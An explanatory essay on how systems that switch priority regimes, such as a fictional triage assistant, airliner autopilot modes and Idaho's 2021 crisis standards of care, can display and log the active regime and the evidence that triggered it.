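# Recording and displaying which value regime an AI system is operating under

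## Value regimes and the errors a record is meant to expose

A value regime is the set of priorities among values that a system applies in one kind of circumstance. Emergency departments ordinarily treat the sickest patients first, but in a disaster with too few beds they may favour the patients whom treatment would help most. Online services may apply one set of rules to adults and another to minors. Software that makes or shapes such decisions also has to decide which circumstances hold. If it gets this wrong, it applies priorities meant for a different situation, and the people affected may never learn that the priorities were switched.

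Proposals to deal with this problem come from aviation, medicine, robotics and law. The two main forms are a sign that shows people which priorities a system is applying and a stored log of those priorities and the evidence for applying them. Comparing them requires a few defined terms. The active regime is the value regime in force when a system makes a given decision. A wrong-regime decision is one made under a regime that does not fit the circumstances. Triggering evidence is the inputs, estimates and thresholds that caused the system to enter a regime or stay in it.

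Some older terms overlap in meaning with "value regime". Computer scientists who build ethical reasoning into software use the term "value system". *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes several ways to represent one, including an ordered list of values, values with numerical importance, and a hierarchy whose priorities depend on context. A value regime is one such ordering, tied to the circumstance that calls for it. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use the term "mode". In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) define a mode as an operating state with a given set of "behaviors, goals, and priorities". Not every mode is a value regime. For example, airplane mode stops a phone from transmitting but does not change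 the weight given to different people's interests.

The appropriate regime can change quickly. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers on how to make AI systems act in accordance with human values and concluded that the relevant context can change between one decision and the next. In their example, a care robot leaves a patient's room and meets a relative or a nurse next door, where different values may need to guide it. They separate this from slower changes, in which a system's stakeholders come to want something else or a society revises its morals over decades. Slower changes call for new regimes, whereas the robot has to pick the right one from those it already has.

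### A triage example

The following case is fictional. A hospital has one intensive-care bed left, and an emergency triage assistant gives it to the patient with the higher score. The assistant rates each patient from 0 to 1 on urgency (how soon the patient will die or deteriorate without the bed) and on survival benefit (how much the bed improves the patient's chances). It has two regimes:

- Ordinary care: score = 0.8 × urgency + 0.2 × survival benefit
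- Crisis care: score = 0.2 × urgency + 0.8 × survival benefit

| | Urgency | Survival benefit | Score in ordinary care | Score in crisis care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Patient B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.74 |

Patient A gets the bed in ordinary care and patient B gets it in crisis care. Each patient is the same in both columns of scores, so the different result comes only from the change of regime. The patients would tie at 0.65 with equal weights, and A scores higher whenever the weight on urgency is above one half.

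Hospitals' actual rules for such emergencies, known as crisis standards of care, are more complicated than a two-term formula, but the tension between the two criteria is real. According to *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, a review of organ allocation in the United States, giving lungs to the sickest candidates does not guarantee that they will live longer than they would have on the waiting list, and focusing on preventing deaths on the list can reduce the total benefit from donated organs.

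Explicit numerical weightings are also used in practice. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the US agency that oversees organ transplantation, publishes the one for lungs. HRSA's *guide to calculating lung composite allocation score* lists eight attributes of a candidate, converts each to a rating between 0 and 100%, multiplies each rating by a fixed weight and adds up the products. Expected survival without a transplant and expected survival after one each have a weight of 23.6111 points. Being under 18 at registration is worth 18.8889 points. The guide states that the weights reflect the relative importance of each attribute. Unlike the triage assistant, the lung score has no second set of weights for emergencies.

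### How a system changes regime

An explicit switch has an identifiable cause. A rule may trigger it, such as one that starts crisis care when the number of free beds falls below a threshold. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, may select the regime. Or a person may declare the change, as when a medical director announces a disaster. Some chat assistants switch by fallback, passing a request to another model, usually one with stricter safeguards or less capability, after an automated check flags it. In each case, a system can record when the switch happened and what evidence triggered it.

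Users may not notice a change of regime. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) lists "indirect mode changes", which happen without a command from the user, and missing feedback about the change among the design flaws that lead to mode confusion, a mismatch between the operator's idea of the machine and its actual state. A doctor who did not start crisis care, and whose screen looks the same as before, has no particular reason to suspect that the system has switched to it.

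The other kind of change happens without a switch. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) distinguishes systems that represent values explicitly, in a utility function or logical rules, from systems that learn them implicitly from patterns in their training data. The triage assistant above is explicit. A large language model is mostly implicit, and its priorities can drift as its input changes. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing only the writing task around a question shifted the rates at which models traded one outcome for another by a median factor of 2.47. Suppose the hospital replaced its formula with a language model that reads the admission notes. A mention of a motorway pile-up in one note might tilt the model towards survival benefit while the surrounding software kept logging "ordinary care".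 The recorded regime, the one in the log, would then differ from the effective regime, the priorities evident in the system's decisions.

Such a shift is not always a fault, because some changes of context ought to change behaviour. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026), in *ContextAdapt*, use honesty as an example. Medical guidance lets a clinician withhold information when disclosure itself would seriously harm the patient, whereas a lawyer owes candour first to the court, even against the client's interests. They propose that a model should change how it applies a value when the governing professional norm changes, and otherwise keep applying it in the same way. *Accounting for Context* (2026) goes further and formalises the idea that context may properly alter how much credence a person gives to one ethical theory over another. To judge whether a system erred in changing its priorities,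 someone therefore has to know what it took the circumstances to be and whether it was right about them.

### Three errors that can look alike

Imagine that patient B gets the bed and patient A's family asks why. At least three different failures could lie behind the same result.

The assistant may have chosen the wrong regime. On an ordinary night, the feed that counts free beds has frozen at a low number, so the assistant has switched to crisis care. B wins by 0.74 to 0.50, although A should have won.

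The assistant may instead have applied the right regime badly. Suppose it is correctly using the ordinary care regime, but a clerk has copied B's urgency of 0.5 into A's file. A's score drops from 0.80 to 0.48, so B ranks above A with 0.56.

The regime itself may also be bad. Even if the disaster is real, every figure is accurate, and the assistant applies the crisis weights exactly as written, A's family could object that weighting survival benefit so heavily shuts out people with chronic illnesses, whose benefit ratings will tend to be low.

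Existing distinctions cover some of these errors. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), which describes a draft transparency standard for autonomous systems, separates verification ("is this system right?") from validation ("is this the right system?"). McKinlay and colleagues report a similar division in the alignment literature between the technical problem of getting a system to follow chosen values and the normative problem of choosing them. The clerk's mistake is a technical problem, and the complaint about chronic illness is a normative one. Wrong-regime decisions are easier to miss because each regime can pass its own tests while nobody tests the step that selects between them.

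A record is most useful for exposing a wrong choice of regime, if it includes the evidence that triggered the choice. From an entry that reads only "crisis care, 02:14", the family can learn which weights applied, but they can't show that those weights should not have applied. If the entry also includes the bed count and the threshold, a reviewer can compare the count with the hospital's admissions for that night and discover that the feed was frozen.

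That comparison needs a source outside the system. Jalaeian and colleagues warn that automation cannot reliably detect its own mismatch with the world, and give the example of an autonomous vehicle whose muddy sensors make a clear road look full of obstacles. *Context Scaling* (2026) similarly distinguishes the actual state of a language model's deployment from the part that reaches the model as context. A log of triggering evidence preserves what reached the system, so a frozen bed count looks the same in the log as a true one until someone checks it against an outside source.

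A system can also choose the wrong regime in two ways, and a log may record only one of them. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi tested whether models recognise exceptions to professional rules. They call it over-triggering when a model invokes an exception whose conditions do not hold, and under-triggering when it keeps to the default although the exception applies. Both were infrequent in their tests, with under-triggering the more common. A triage assistant that writes an entry only when it switches regimes will leave no record of its error if it stays in ordinary care through a real disaster. Triggering evidence therefore has to include the reasons for staying in a regime.

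To expose the clerk's mistake, a record must include the patients' ratings and the formula as well as the name of the regime. A reviewer can then recompute A's 0.48, see that the arithmetic is correct, and check the urgency rating against the medical chart. If a language model replaced the formula, the reviewer would have no such simple calculation to repeat.

A regime record can do little to expose a badly designed regime, as the dispute over the American lung allocation score shows. On 20 November 2025 the board of the national transplant network raised the weight on placement efficiency, which favours short distances between donor and recipient hospitals, from 10% to 15% of the score. It cut the other weights in proportion, so the two survival terms fell from 25 points each to 23.6111. HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* attributes the change to a rise in organs going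 to patients out of the listed order, which the board hoped to reduce. Patients and transplant physicians wrote in to ask for a reversal. Some argued that patients who depend on organs from far away would wait longer and that more of them would die, and several noted that the network's own lung committee had unanimously opposed the change. Both sets of weights are public, so nobody in this dispute needs a log to find out which one applied. They disagree about what the weights should be. Many records together could provide useful evidence of which groups keep losing under a regime, but someone would still have to judge whether the losses are fair.

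### Display and record

A regime display shows users or affected people which regime is currently active. A regime record is a stored, time-stamped entry that names the active regime, the evidence that triggered it and the rules it applied. Winfield and colleagues make much the same distinction, treating transparency as both a real-time property and a means of tracing past events.

The display is for people who can still intervene. A doctor who sees "crisis care" on the screen during a quiet shift can question it before the bed goes to patient B. A label alone gives the doctor rather little information for this. Jalaeian and colleagues advise that a display should show the current mode, its goals, how the system works in that mode and what would cause it to change modes. They also advise keeping the current mode visible at all times. They drew this advice from 120 articles and revised it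 after two rounds of comments from practitioners, and they acknowledge that its effectiveness still needs empirical testing.

The record is for people who judge a decision afterwards, once the bed has been allocated. It can make the decision reviewable, which means that an outsider can reconstruct how the system made it and judge it. A decision is contestable only if an affected person can also challenge it before someone with the power to change it, and a hospital could keep excellent logs without offering a way to do this. The record and the on-screen banner can't replace each other, because a banner leaves no trace for an inquiry and a log that nobody reads until the following month comes too late to help patient A.

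Who gets the information also matters. The draft standard that Winfield and colleagues describe sets separate transparency levels, from 0 to 5, for users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses, so a system can do well for investigators and badly for everyone else. In the triage case, the user is the doctor, and patient A, who has the most at stake, may never see the screen. Even users tend to fare worse than professionals. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), a study of generative AI in general, end users reported an average transparency gap of 35 points across 13 features, compared with 22 for policymakers and 17 for people who build the systems. Only 28% of end users said that current practices reflect their goals very well, compared with 53% of builders.

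It also matters who holds the stored records. The EU's AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses the system under its authority. The triage software company would be the provider and the hospital the deployer. If only those two hold the log, patient A's family depends on one of them to produce it.

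The same questions therefore apply to any system that changes regime, in a cockpit as much as in a hospital:

- What did the system show about the active regime at the time?
- Who saw it: the operator, the affected person, or neither?
- What did the system store?
- Did the stored entry include the triggering evidence, or only the name of the regime?
- Who could obtain the record, and what could they do with it?

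## Aircraft: mode displays and flight-data recorders

Airliners display the active mode to the crew and also record it. Decades of accident reports and simulator studies show how well crews read the display and what investigators can learn from the record.

The flight mode annunciator is a row of short labels on the primary flight display, the screen in front of each pilot that also shows speed, altitude and the aircraft's tilt. The labels name the automatic modes currently controlling thrust, direction and vertical path. Rosenkrans (2008), in *Autoflight Audit*, reproduces a generic layout, with engaged modes in green on the top line and armed modes, which are waiting to take over, in white below. He quotes Boeing researchers who say a typical airliner has about 25 modes.

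Many mode changes happen without any action by the pilots. In a December 2007 case that Rosenkrans describes, a Boeing 737 hit another aircraft's wake during a turn, and its guidance system dropped out of the mode that steers to a chosen heading. Neither pilot noticed until air traffic control corrected them, when the aircraft was about 70 degrees off course.

Mode confusion in a cockpit covers two problems. Pilots may be wrong about which mode the aircraft is in, or they may know the mode but misunderstand what the aircraft will do in it. A mode label can help with the first problem but does little for the second.

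### What the recorder stores

A flight-data recorder stores measurements from the aircraft throughout each flight. The US rule for airlines is section 121.344 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes*. The current text in the eCFR lists 91 parameters, including "Autopilot engagement status" (item 10) and "Automatic Flight Control System (AFCS) modes and engagement status, including autothrottle" (item 25). The autothrottle adjusts engine thrust automatically.

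The number of parameters an aircraft must record depends on its age. Aircraft built after 19 August 2002 must record the first 88 on the list, and those built after 11 October 1991 must record at least the first 34, so both groups record modes. For older aircraft the basic minimum is the first 18 or 22, which show whether the autopilot was on but not its mode. The list has grown with experience. According to the FAA's *Revisions to Digital Flight Data Recorder Rules* (1997), investigators asked for more parameters after accidents involving two Boeing 737s that already had recorders.

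The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix M to Part 121* (2012) requires the recorder to sample the modes once a second, and the stored values should show which primary modes are controlling the aircraft's flight path and speed. The appendix also lists values that describe the circumstances of a mode change, such as airspeed, thrust lever position, and the altitude and speed that the pilots selected. It does not list the reason for a mode change. Investigators have to infer the reason from the other values, which they can do because engineers specified the conditions under which each mode starts and ends.

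### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 arriving from Incheon, South Korea, struck a seawall at San Francisco International Airport. Three of the 307 people on board died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the sequence in *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*. Five nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft was well above its intended path, and the pilot flying tried to descend faster. The table shows what he did, how the automation responded, and which items in the US recorder rule correspond to each step.

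| Pilot's action | Response of the automation | Corresponding recorder items |
|---|---|---|
| Selected "flight level change speed", an autopilot mode that flies to a preselected altitude | Began to climb, because the aircraft was below that altitude | Autopilot mode, selected altitude |
| Disconnected the autopilot and moved the thrust levers to idle | Autothrottle changed to HOLD, a mode in which it does not control airspeed | Autopilot engagement, thrust lever position, autothrottle mode |
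| Pitched the nose down | Autothrottle stayed in HOLD and thrust stayed at idle | Pitch, engine thrust, airspeed |

The annunciator worked as designed. According to a 2014 HindSight article by the chairman of the NTSB's operational factors group, the word HOLD appeared in green in front of each pilot. The pilot flying, the instructor monitoring him and the observer behind them all missed the change. The instructor probably missed it because he was waiting for the aircraft to slow enough for the next flap setting, according to *Asiana 214* in the trade publication AIN.

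At 500 feet the airspeed was falling rapidly but had just reached the correct value of 137 knots, so a single glance at it would have been reassuring. The crew noticed the low speed at about 200 feet but did not abandon the landing and start a go-around until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away.

Reading the HOLD label might not have been enough to save the pilots, because they also needed to know that the autothrottle would not protect them from flying too slowly in that mode. If a pilot disconnects the 777's autothrottle completely, it can "wake up" and add thrust when the aircraft gets too slow. Informa Markets reports that a captain in the crew had seen this in simulator training and was "astonished" by it. The feature does not work in HOLD, and neither Asiana's training nor Boeing's manuals mentioned the exception. According to AOPA, an association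 of aircraft owners and pilots, both pilots expected the autothrottle to prevent a dangerous loss of speed and turned their attention elsewhere.

The crew could have restored speed control without understanding the problem by following Asiana's procedure for visual approaches. The procedure was to switch off both flight directors, which display steering guidance, at the same time. AIN reports that this would have reset the autothrottle and let it control airspeed again, but the pilots never had both off at once.

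Asiana argued that the crew's trust in the autothrottle was reasonable and that Boeing should have designed it to maintain speed in HOLD. KQED reports that US and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem. Asiana's objection concerns the design of the mode, so a more noticeable label would not address it.

The NTSB reconstructed the approach in an animation, and the slides in its *Operational Factors* presentation show in turn the flight level change selection, the change to HOLD and the flight director switches. Recorder data suit this kind of reconstruction because the US specification requires the stored values to match in time to within one second. The Asiana flight operated under Part 129, which covers foreign airlines, rather than Part 121, which contains section 121.344. Recorder data can establish that the autothrottle was in HOLD, but not whether anyone read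 the label or what they thought it meant. Investigators had to rely on the pilots' own accounts to learn what they believed.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause had four parts:

- the crew's mismanagement of the descent during the visual approach
- the pilot flying's "unintended deactivation of automatic airspeed control"
- the crew's inadequate monitoring of airspeed
- their delay in starting a go-around after they knew that the aircraft was too low and too slow.

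It also named five contributing factors. The first was the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot systems, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training described inadequately, making a mode error more likely. The others were nonstandard communication about those systems, inadequate training in visual approaches, inadequate supervision by the instructor, and fatigue. The missed mode change was therefore one of several causes, and a crew that kept watching the airspeed could have recovered without noticing the mode label.

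### What pilots look at

Simulator studies show that the Asiana crew's oversight was not unusual. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes one of the best-known experiments, on which Randall Mumaw of Boeing worked with the psychologists Nadine Sarter and Christopher Wickens. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines each flew a one-hour trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a Boeing 747-400 simulator while the researchers tracked their eyes. Three times during the flight, the researchers put a false label on the annunciator, naming a mode that would not normally appear at that point, while the aircraft kept flying as before.

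*Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024) summarises the results, which the team published in 2007. Pilots spent an average of 2.5% of the time looking at the annunciator. Their glances at it lasted 0.40 seconds on average, compared with 0.60 seconds for other instruments on the same screen. Between 10 and 12 of the 20 pilots looked at each of the three false labels, but only one pilot noticed that a label was wrong, and only once.

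The experiment probably overstates the danger for two reasons. Since the false labels did not affect the flight, a pilot who relied on speed and altitude would have found nothing wrong. The person in the second pilot's seat was also acting as an experimenter, so the pilot flying had no independent colleague to catch mistakes. In airline service, the monitoring pilot looks at the annunciator more often than the pilot flying does, according to Sarter's review of eye-tracking research.

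An earlier experiment avoids the first weakness. In 1995, researchers triggered vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded and that did affect the flight. Rosenkrans reports that the annunciator showed every change normally, but 11 of the 12 pilots deviated significantly from the intended path. In another study that Sarter cites, pilots never visually checked 40% of mode changes. Pilots who check a change mostly do so within 10 seconds, and those who have not looked within 20 seconds tend to miss it.

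These results need an explanation, because airline pilots are highly trained and know where the annunciator is. Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020), in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, argue that monitoring means comparing an indication with an expected value. For example, a pilot who starts a delayed descent should expect the autopilot to show one vertical mode at first and another as the aircraft nears its planned path. Without that expectation, the pilot has no basis for recognising that a label is incorrect. They also point out that the fastest-changing indications, such as speed and altitude, are directly in front of the pilot and easy to check, and that few indications on a flight deck use colour or flashing to attract attention.

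A regime display could fail in the same way. A doctor will question a "crisis care" label only if they look at it, expected a different one, and know what it changes. The aviation evidence gives no reason to assume that all three conditions hold just because the label is always visible.

### Making mode changes harder to miss

One approach is to highlight the mode change. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recommends a feature such as boxing or flashing for about 10 seconds when an armed mode engages. Boeing's displays draw a temporary green box around a new mode, which doesn't help a pilot who looks only after the box has disappeared. According to Rosenkrans, Boeing's own research found that pilots still missed 30–40% of the changes.

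Another approach puts the cue where pilots already look. Researchers at Cranfield University tested a display that drew green borders around readings such as airspeed, altitude or heading after a mode change. Pupil Labs reports in *Augmented visualization cues on primary flight display facilitating pilots' monitoring performance* that pilots looked at this display more often and for shorter periods. The result is encouraging but limited, because Pupil Labs made the eye tracker used in the study, and the 747 experiment showed that pilots can look at a mode label without understanding that it is wrong.

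Pilots can hear an alert even when they are looking elsewhere. The FAA guidance suggests audible alerts for situations such as an autopilot nearing the limits of its control, so that the pilot can take over before it disconnects, which specialists call "bark before bite". Pilots would probably start to ignore the sound if every routine mode change triggered one, so designers have to choose which changes should.

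In 2003 the US Commercial Aviation Safety Team proposed an alert for when the desired mode conflicts with the aircraft's energy state, which depends on its speed and height. Such an alert is closer to what the Asiana crew needed, because it responds to a mismatch between the mode and the circumstances rather than to a change of mode. It is feasible because an aircraft can measure its speed and height separately from the mode. A triage assistant would need a similarly independent source, such as the hospital's admissions count.

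Designers can also reduce the number of modes. Boeing has presented a concept for a flight guidance system with seven modes and labels that describe what the aircraft is doing, such as "CLIMB" and "LEFT TURN". Pilots would no longer have to memorise separate rules for each mode, so the design addresses misunderstanding as well as inattention. Rosenkrans reports Boeing's argument that the system would be simpler and more consistent, but doesn't compare error rates.

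Even with better displays, pilots still have to keep track of the mode. The Flight Safety Foundation's accident-reduction tool kit, which Rosenkrans also describes, recommends that they monitor the annunciator and call out every mode change. This gives the other pilot a chance to object, although both may share the same misunderstanding, as the Asiana pilots did.

### Where the comparison breaks down

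The flight recorder has inspired a proposal for similar recorders in robots, and some automated cars also record their driving mode. But unlike many AI systems, aircraft have discrete modes that engineers defined. The autothrottle, for example, is either in HOLD or in some other mode, and the recorder can store that value directly. Even in such systems, the display may be incomplete. Rosenkrans reports that researchers from NASA and the avionics company Rockwell Collins analysed a simplified model of a regional jet's guidance system and found hidden modes and missing feedback about the current mode.

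A triage assistant with two fixed formulas has a discrete state that a recorder can store, like an aircraft's mode, but a language model doing the same job may have no such state.

The consequences of a wrong mode are also easier to see in an aircraft. Flight modes determine which quantities the automation controls, such as speed or altitude, and a wrong one often produces a deviation that instruments or air traffic controllers can detect. A triage assistant's weights, unlike flight modes, rank some people's interests above others'. If the weights are wrong, a patient still gets the bed, and there is no visible deviation.

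Flight-recorder data also serve a different purpose from a record meant for the person affected. The NTSB, which is independent of the airline and the manufacturer, investigates to prevent further accidents. *Pilot in Asiana crash was 'very concerned' about routine landing*, published in The Christian Science Monitor before the NTSB's hearing on the crash, reported that the hearing would not assign blame but would try to understand how the crash happened. This may make it easier for people to speak candidly; the pilot flying told investigators that he had been stressed about the approach. According to the NTSB, the investigation produced 27 safety recommendations, including 15 to the FAA, 4 to Asiana and 2 to Boeing. These can make later flights safer, but they do not compensate an injured passenger. Patient A's family would want someone to decide whether the hospital had wronged her and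 what it owed her.

The retention rules reflect the same purpose. After an accident that ends a flight and requires immediate notification of the NTSB, the airline must keep the recorder data for at least 60 days, or longer if the NTSB or the FAA asks. Otherwise, the eCFR text generally requires it to keep only the last 25 hours of operation. An aircraft that flies ten hours a day could overwrite a flight's data within three days. That is usually long enough for a crash, because people know about it at once. If crisis-care records were kept only that long, a family that first learned about crisis care from a letter a month later would have no records to examine.

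## Hospitals: declared crisis care and audited emergency access

Hospitals have two established ways of setting aside their usual rules. In a disaster, a public authority can declare crisis standards of care, which let hospitals put saving the most lives ahead of giving each patient the usual treatment. The declaration can cover a whole state for months. At any time, a clinician facing an emergency can override the privacy limits on one patient's electronic record. The override gives only that clinician access, and the system logs it. In both cases people set the rules aside under pressure, and the quality of their record of doing so depends heavily on what they have time to write down.

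### Conventional, contingency and crisis care

The American scheme for disasters comes from the Institute of Medicine, now the National Academy of Medicine and part of the US National Academies. Butler, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *US Clinicians’ Experiences and Perspectives on Resource Limitation and Patient Care*, describe how a hospital moves through it:

- Conventional care: the hospital works as usual.
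- Contingency care: the hospital adapts and redistributes its resources, but patients still get care that is functionally equivalent to the usual kind.
- Crisis care: the hospital can no longer maintain that standard and directs care to where it will most benefit the population as a whole.

In crisis care, a specialised triage team decides who gets scarce treatments such as ventilators. This is meant to make the process fairer and to spare bedside clinicians from rationing care among their own patients.

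Only the move to crisis care changes the value regime. A hospital in contingency care may open extra beds in a recovery room or lengthen shifts, but it still tries to give every patient the care they need.

Hospitals and states use indicators and triggers to decide when to act. An indicator is a measurement or forecast of demand or supply, such as the number of free intensive-care beds. A trigger is the point at which an indicator warrants action. Both are triggering evidence. *Allocation of Scarce Resources in a Pandemic*, a review of state plans, singles out Arizona's plan for its well-defined indicators, triggers and lines of authority, covering supplies, staff and space. Colorado's plan has a ten-step activation process with local triggers.

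Some indicators are much easier to read than others. A triage team member told Butler and colleagues that a missing bed is obvious. It is harder to say when a hospital has run out of nurses, since a manager could ask one to stay for a second 12-hour shift. A staffing trigger therefore involves someone's judgement, and a reviewer would need to know who made it and how many nurses were on duty.

Clinicians who know which regime is active can avoid mistakes at the bedside. Another clinician in the same study described intensive-care colleagues who wondered whether it was appropriate to offer continuous dialysis to patients extremely ill with COVID-19. The clinician reminded them that the hospital was not in crisis care, so the usual principles applied.

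### Idaho's declaration in September 2021

Idaho adopted its procedure for activating crisis standards of care as a temporary rule in December 2020. Bowen (2021), in *Crisis Standards of Care for Healthcare Entities*, forwarded the text to state legislators. Whoever asks for activation must tell an advisory committee what is scarce and what they have already done about it. State officials then present the options for state and federal help. If the committee finds that no options remain and the scarcity is severe enough, it recommends activation to the director of the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare, who makes the declaration. In a rapidly developing disaster, the director can declare first and convene the committee afterwards.

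Kootenai Health, a hospital in the northern city of Coeur d'Alene, made the first request. The committee met by video on 6 September 2021, and the director activated crisis standards the same day. According to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *Idaho activates Crisis Standards of Care in North Idaho*, the decision affected ten hospitals and health systems. St. Luke's Health System, the state's largest healthcare provider, made the next request. The committee met on 15 September, and the director extended the standards to the whole state the following day.

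The rule requires officials to notify hospitals, the media and the public immediately. Boone (2021), in *Idaho enacts crisis hospital care standards amid COVID surge*, reported for the Associated Press that the department "quietly enacted" the first activation on a Monday and announced it the next morning. A patient admitted on Monday night would have had no public notice of the change.

For the north, the department cited a severe shortage of staff and beds. In both cases it said the committee had found all contingency measures exhausted, but neither announcement included a bed count or a threshold. The Spokesman-Review's *‘I’m scared for all of us’* reported more than 600 Idaho residents in hospital with COVID-19, compared with a peak of just over 400 the previous winter. Boise State Public Radio (2021) put the number on ventilators at 112, nearly double the figure in that earlier surge.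 An outsider could use such news figures to check that the emergency was real, but not whether the state had applied a consistent threshold.

At St. Luke's, intensive-care nurses who normally looked after one or two patients now had about three each, according to The Spokesman-Review. The hospital stopped some operations and planned to treat certain breast, prostate and bladder tumours without surgery until surgeons could operate. Kootenai Health treated less seriously ill COVID-19 patients in a former conference room. But the chief clinical officer of Saint Alphonsus, another Boise health system, said that to his knowledge nobody in Idaho had yet faced the most extreme form of rationing, losing life support so that a patient with a better prognosis could have it. St. Luke's set up its team for the ethics of such decisions only that week, Boise State Public Radio reported.

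The declaration allowed hospitals to change their priorities but did not require them to. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare said that hospitals would implement crisis standards as needed under their own policies, and that some would continue as they were. The state's record therefore doesn't show which regime a particular ward was operating under. If patient A had been in a Boise hospital that week, her family could have learned from the state that crisis care was permitted, but would have needed the hospital's records to find out whether it had affected her.

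The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare also announced when each period of crisis care began and ended. The dates below come from those announcements, including *Idaho deactivates crisis standards of care except for north Idaho*, the notice of the final deactivation in December 2021, and *Idaho activates crisis standards of care in three health districts*.

| Date | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
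| 6 September 2021 | Activated in northern Idaho | Severe shortage of staff and beds |
| 16 September 2021 | Extended to the whole state | Surge in patients had exhausted existing resources |
| 22 November 2021 | Ended everywhere except the northern Panhandle district | Surge no longer exceeded resources elsewhere |
| 20 December 2021 | Ended in the Panhandle | Hospitals had returned to contingency care |
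| 24 January 2022 | Activated in three southern districts | Severe shortages of staff and blood |

This is a reasonable regime record for a state. It lists the regime, place, time and reason for each change, including each return to normal, but does not cover individual decisions.

### What people could challenge

Idaho had also published its guidance on ranking patients. Medical Xpress (2021) reported that priority scores in Idaho and Montana took account of how well a patient's major organs were working. Idaho's policy broke ties in favor of children, then women at least 28 weeks into a viable pregnancy, then people in younger age bands, and then people whose work was vital to the public health response. A lottery settled any remaining ties. According to KREM, a television station in the region, the guidance also allowed for a universal do-not-resuscitate order for adult hospital patients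 during a declared crisis.

Six days after the statewide declaration, Justice in Aging, an advocacy group for older people on low incomes, asked the federal health department's Office for Civil Rights to investigate. *Age Discrimination in Idaho’s Crisis Standards of Care* (2021) pointed out that a 61-year-old could lose a ventilator to a 60-year-old in the same clinical condition, because the age bands changed at 61. The policy's preface ruled out age discrimination. The group also objected to the organ failure score, citing research in which it overestimated the risk of death for Black patients compared with white patients.

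As in the dispute over lung allocation, the published rules were enough to support a complaint about the regime's design. A family who believed a hospital had applied those rules to the wrong patient, or on a night when it had enough ventilators, would need much more detailed records.

The Idaho Legislature's *Crisis Standards of Care Act* (2022) later required more reporting. Within a week of activation, or as soon as feasible, the director must send the governor and legislative leaders a written report on the exact nature of the shortage. Each facility operating under crisis standards must also report daily on its conditions and assess whether the standards are still necessary, so there is evidence for staying in crisis care as well as for entering it.

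The Act also creates an office of patient ombudsman during a declared crisis. The ombudsman receives complaints from patients and families and advocates for people harmed by crisis care, but the Act does not give the office power to reverse a hospital's decision. The office must close within three weeks of the end of the declaration, so a family that learned about crisis care after that could not use it.

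### Rationing without a declaration

Clinicians can ration care when nobody has declared a crisis. Idaho's rule explicitly allowed hospitals to use their own allocation protocols in an emergency without state activation. In practice, clinicians sometimes rationed care without a declaration or a protocol.

Butler and colleagues interviewed 61 clinicians from 15 states in April and May 2020. One in the South said that planning had focused on ventilators and intensive-care beds, although dialysis was among the scarcest resources, and asked what would happen if dialysis ran short but the rest of the hospital had not declared an emergency. The team did not depend on a trigger in the hospital's plan to begin triage. It went through its patient list at the start of the week and sorted patients into three groups: those who needed dialysis on particular days, those who would probably benefit from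 a session, and those it could manage with medicine if necessary.

Later interviews found the same problem even in states that had declared crisis capacity. *Experiences of US Clinicians Contending With Health Care Resource Scarcity* (Butler, Wightman and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 23 clinicians in California, Texas, Minnesota and Idaho between December 2020 and December 2021. Of the 21 who completed a background survey, 15 said their state had declared crisis capacity, 4 said it had not, and 2 did not know. Several clinicians believed they had been working in crisis conditions long before any declaration, or without one.

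One Idaho clinician said that the hospital had never activated its triage committee, and that beds went to whoever came first or to the patient whose doctor phoned first when one opened. Another said that the guidelines were supposed to spread the distress of triage, but that it fell on frontline staff who were rationing alone. An Idaho clinician also described attempting resuscitation on everyone who wanted it, regardless of prognosis, although the hospital was in crisis care and short of epinephrine, a drug used in resuscitation. The recorded regime was crisis care, but the regime in effect was much closer to ordinary care or to chance.

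The opposite mismatch also occurred. A Minnesota clinician had two patients waiting for a bed in a long-term care hospital. When a bed opened up, the clinician gave it to a patient of about 50 and sent an 80-year-old to an ordinary ward, later recalling that "there wasn't a ton of thought" behind the choice. The younger patient clearly had better prospects of rehabilitation, so the decision may have been right. But the clinician made it alone and on the spot, without the scoring system or triage team that the national scheme envisaged.

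Butler and colleagues recruited small samples, partly by asking participants to suggest colleagues, so these accounts cannot establish how common such rationing was. They do help explain why a later review would be difficult. A medical chart normally describes one patient. The 80-year-old's chart might record a ward admission and a plausible medical reason for it, without mentioning the other patient or the single available bed. A reviewer who read only that chart might not notice that rationing had occurred.

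Clinicians may also disagree about whether they are rationing at all. One described a plan to run each dialysis machine for 12 hours on and 12 hours off to reach more patients, called it rationing, then said it really wouldn't be. Legal worries could make people even less willing to use the word. An Idaho clinician doubted that crisis standards would help much in a lawsuit and did not want to test them in one. A system that records decisions only when someone selects the label "crisis care" would miss many of these.

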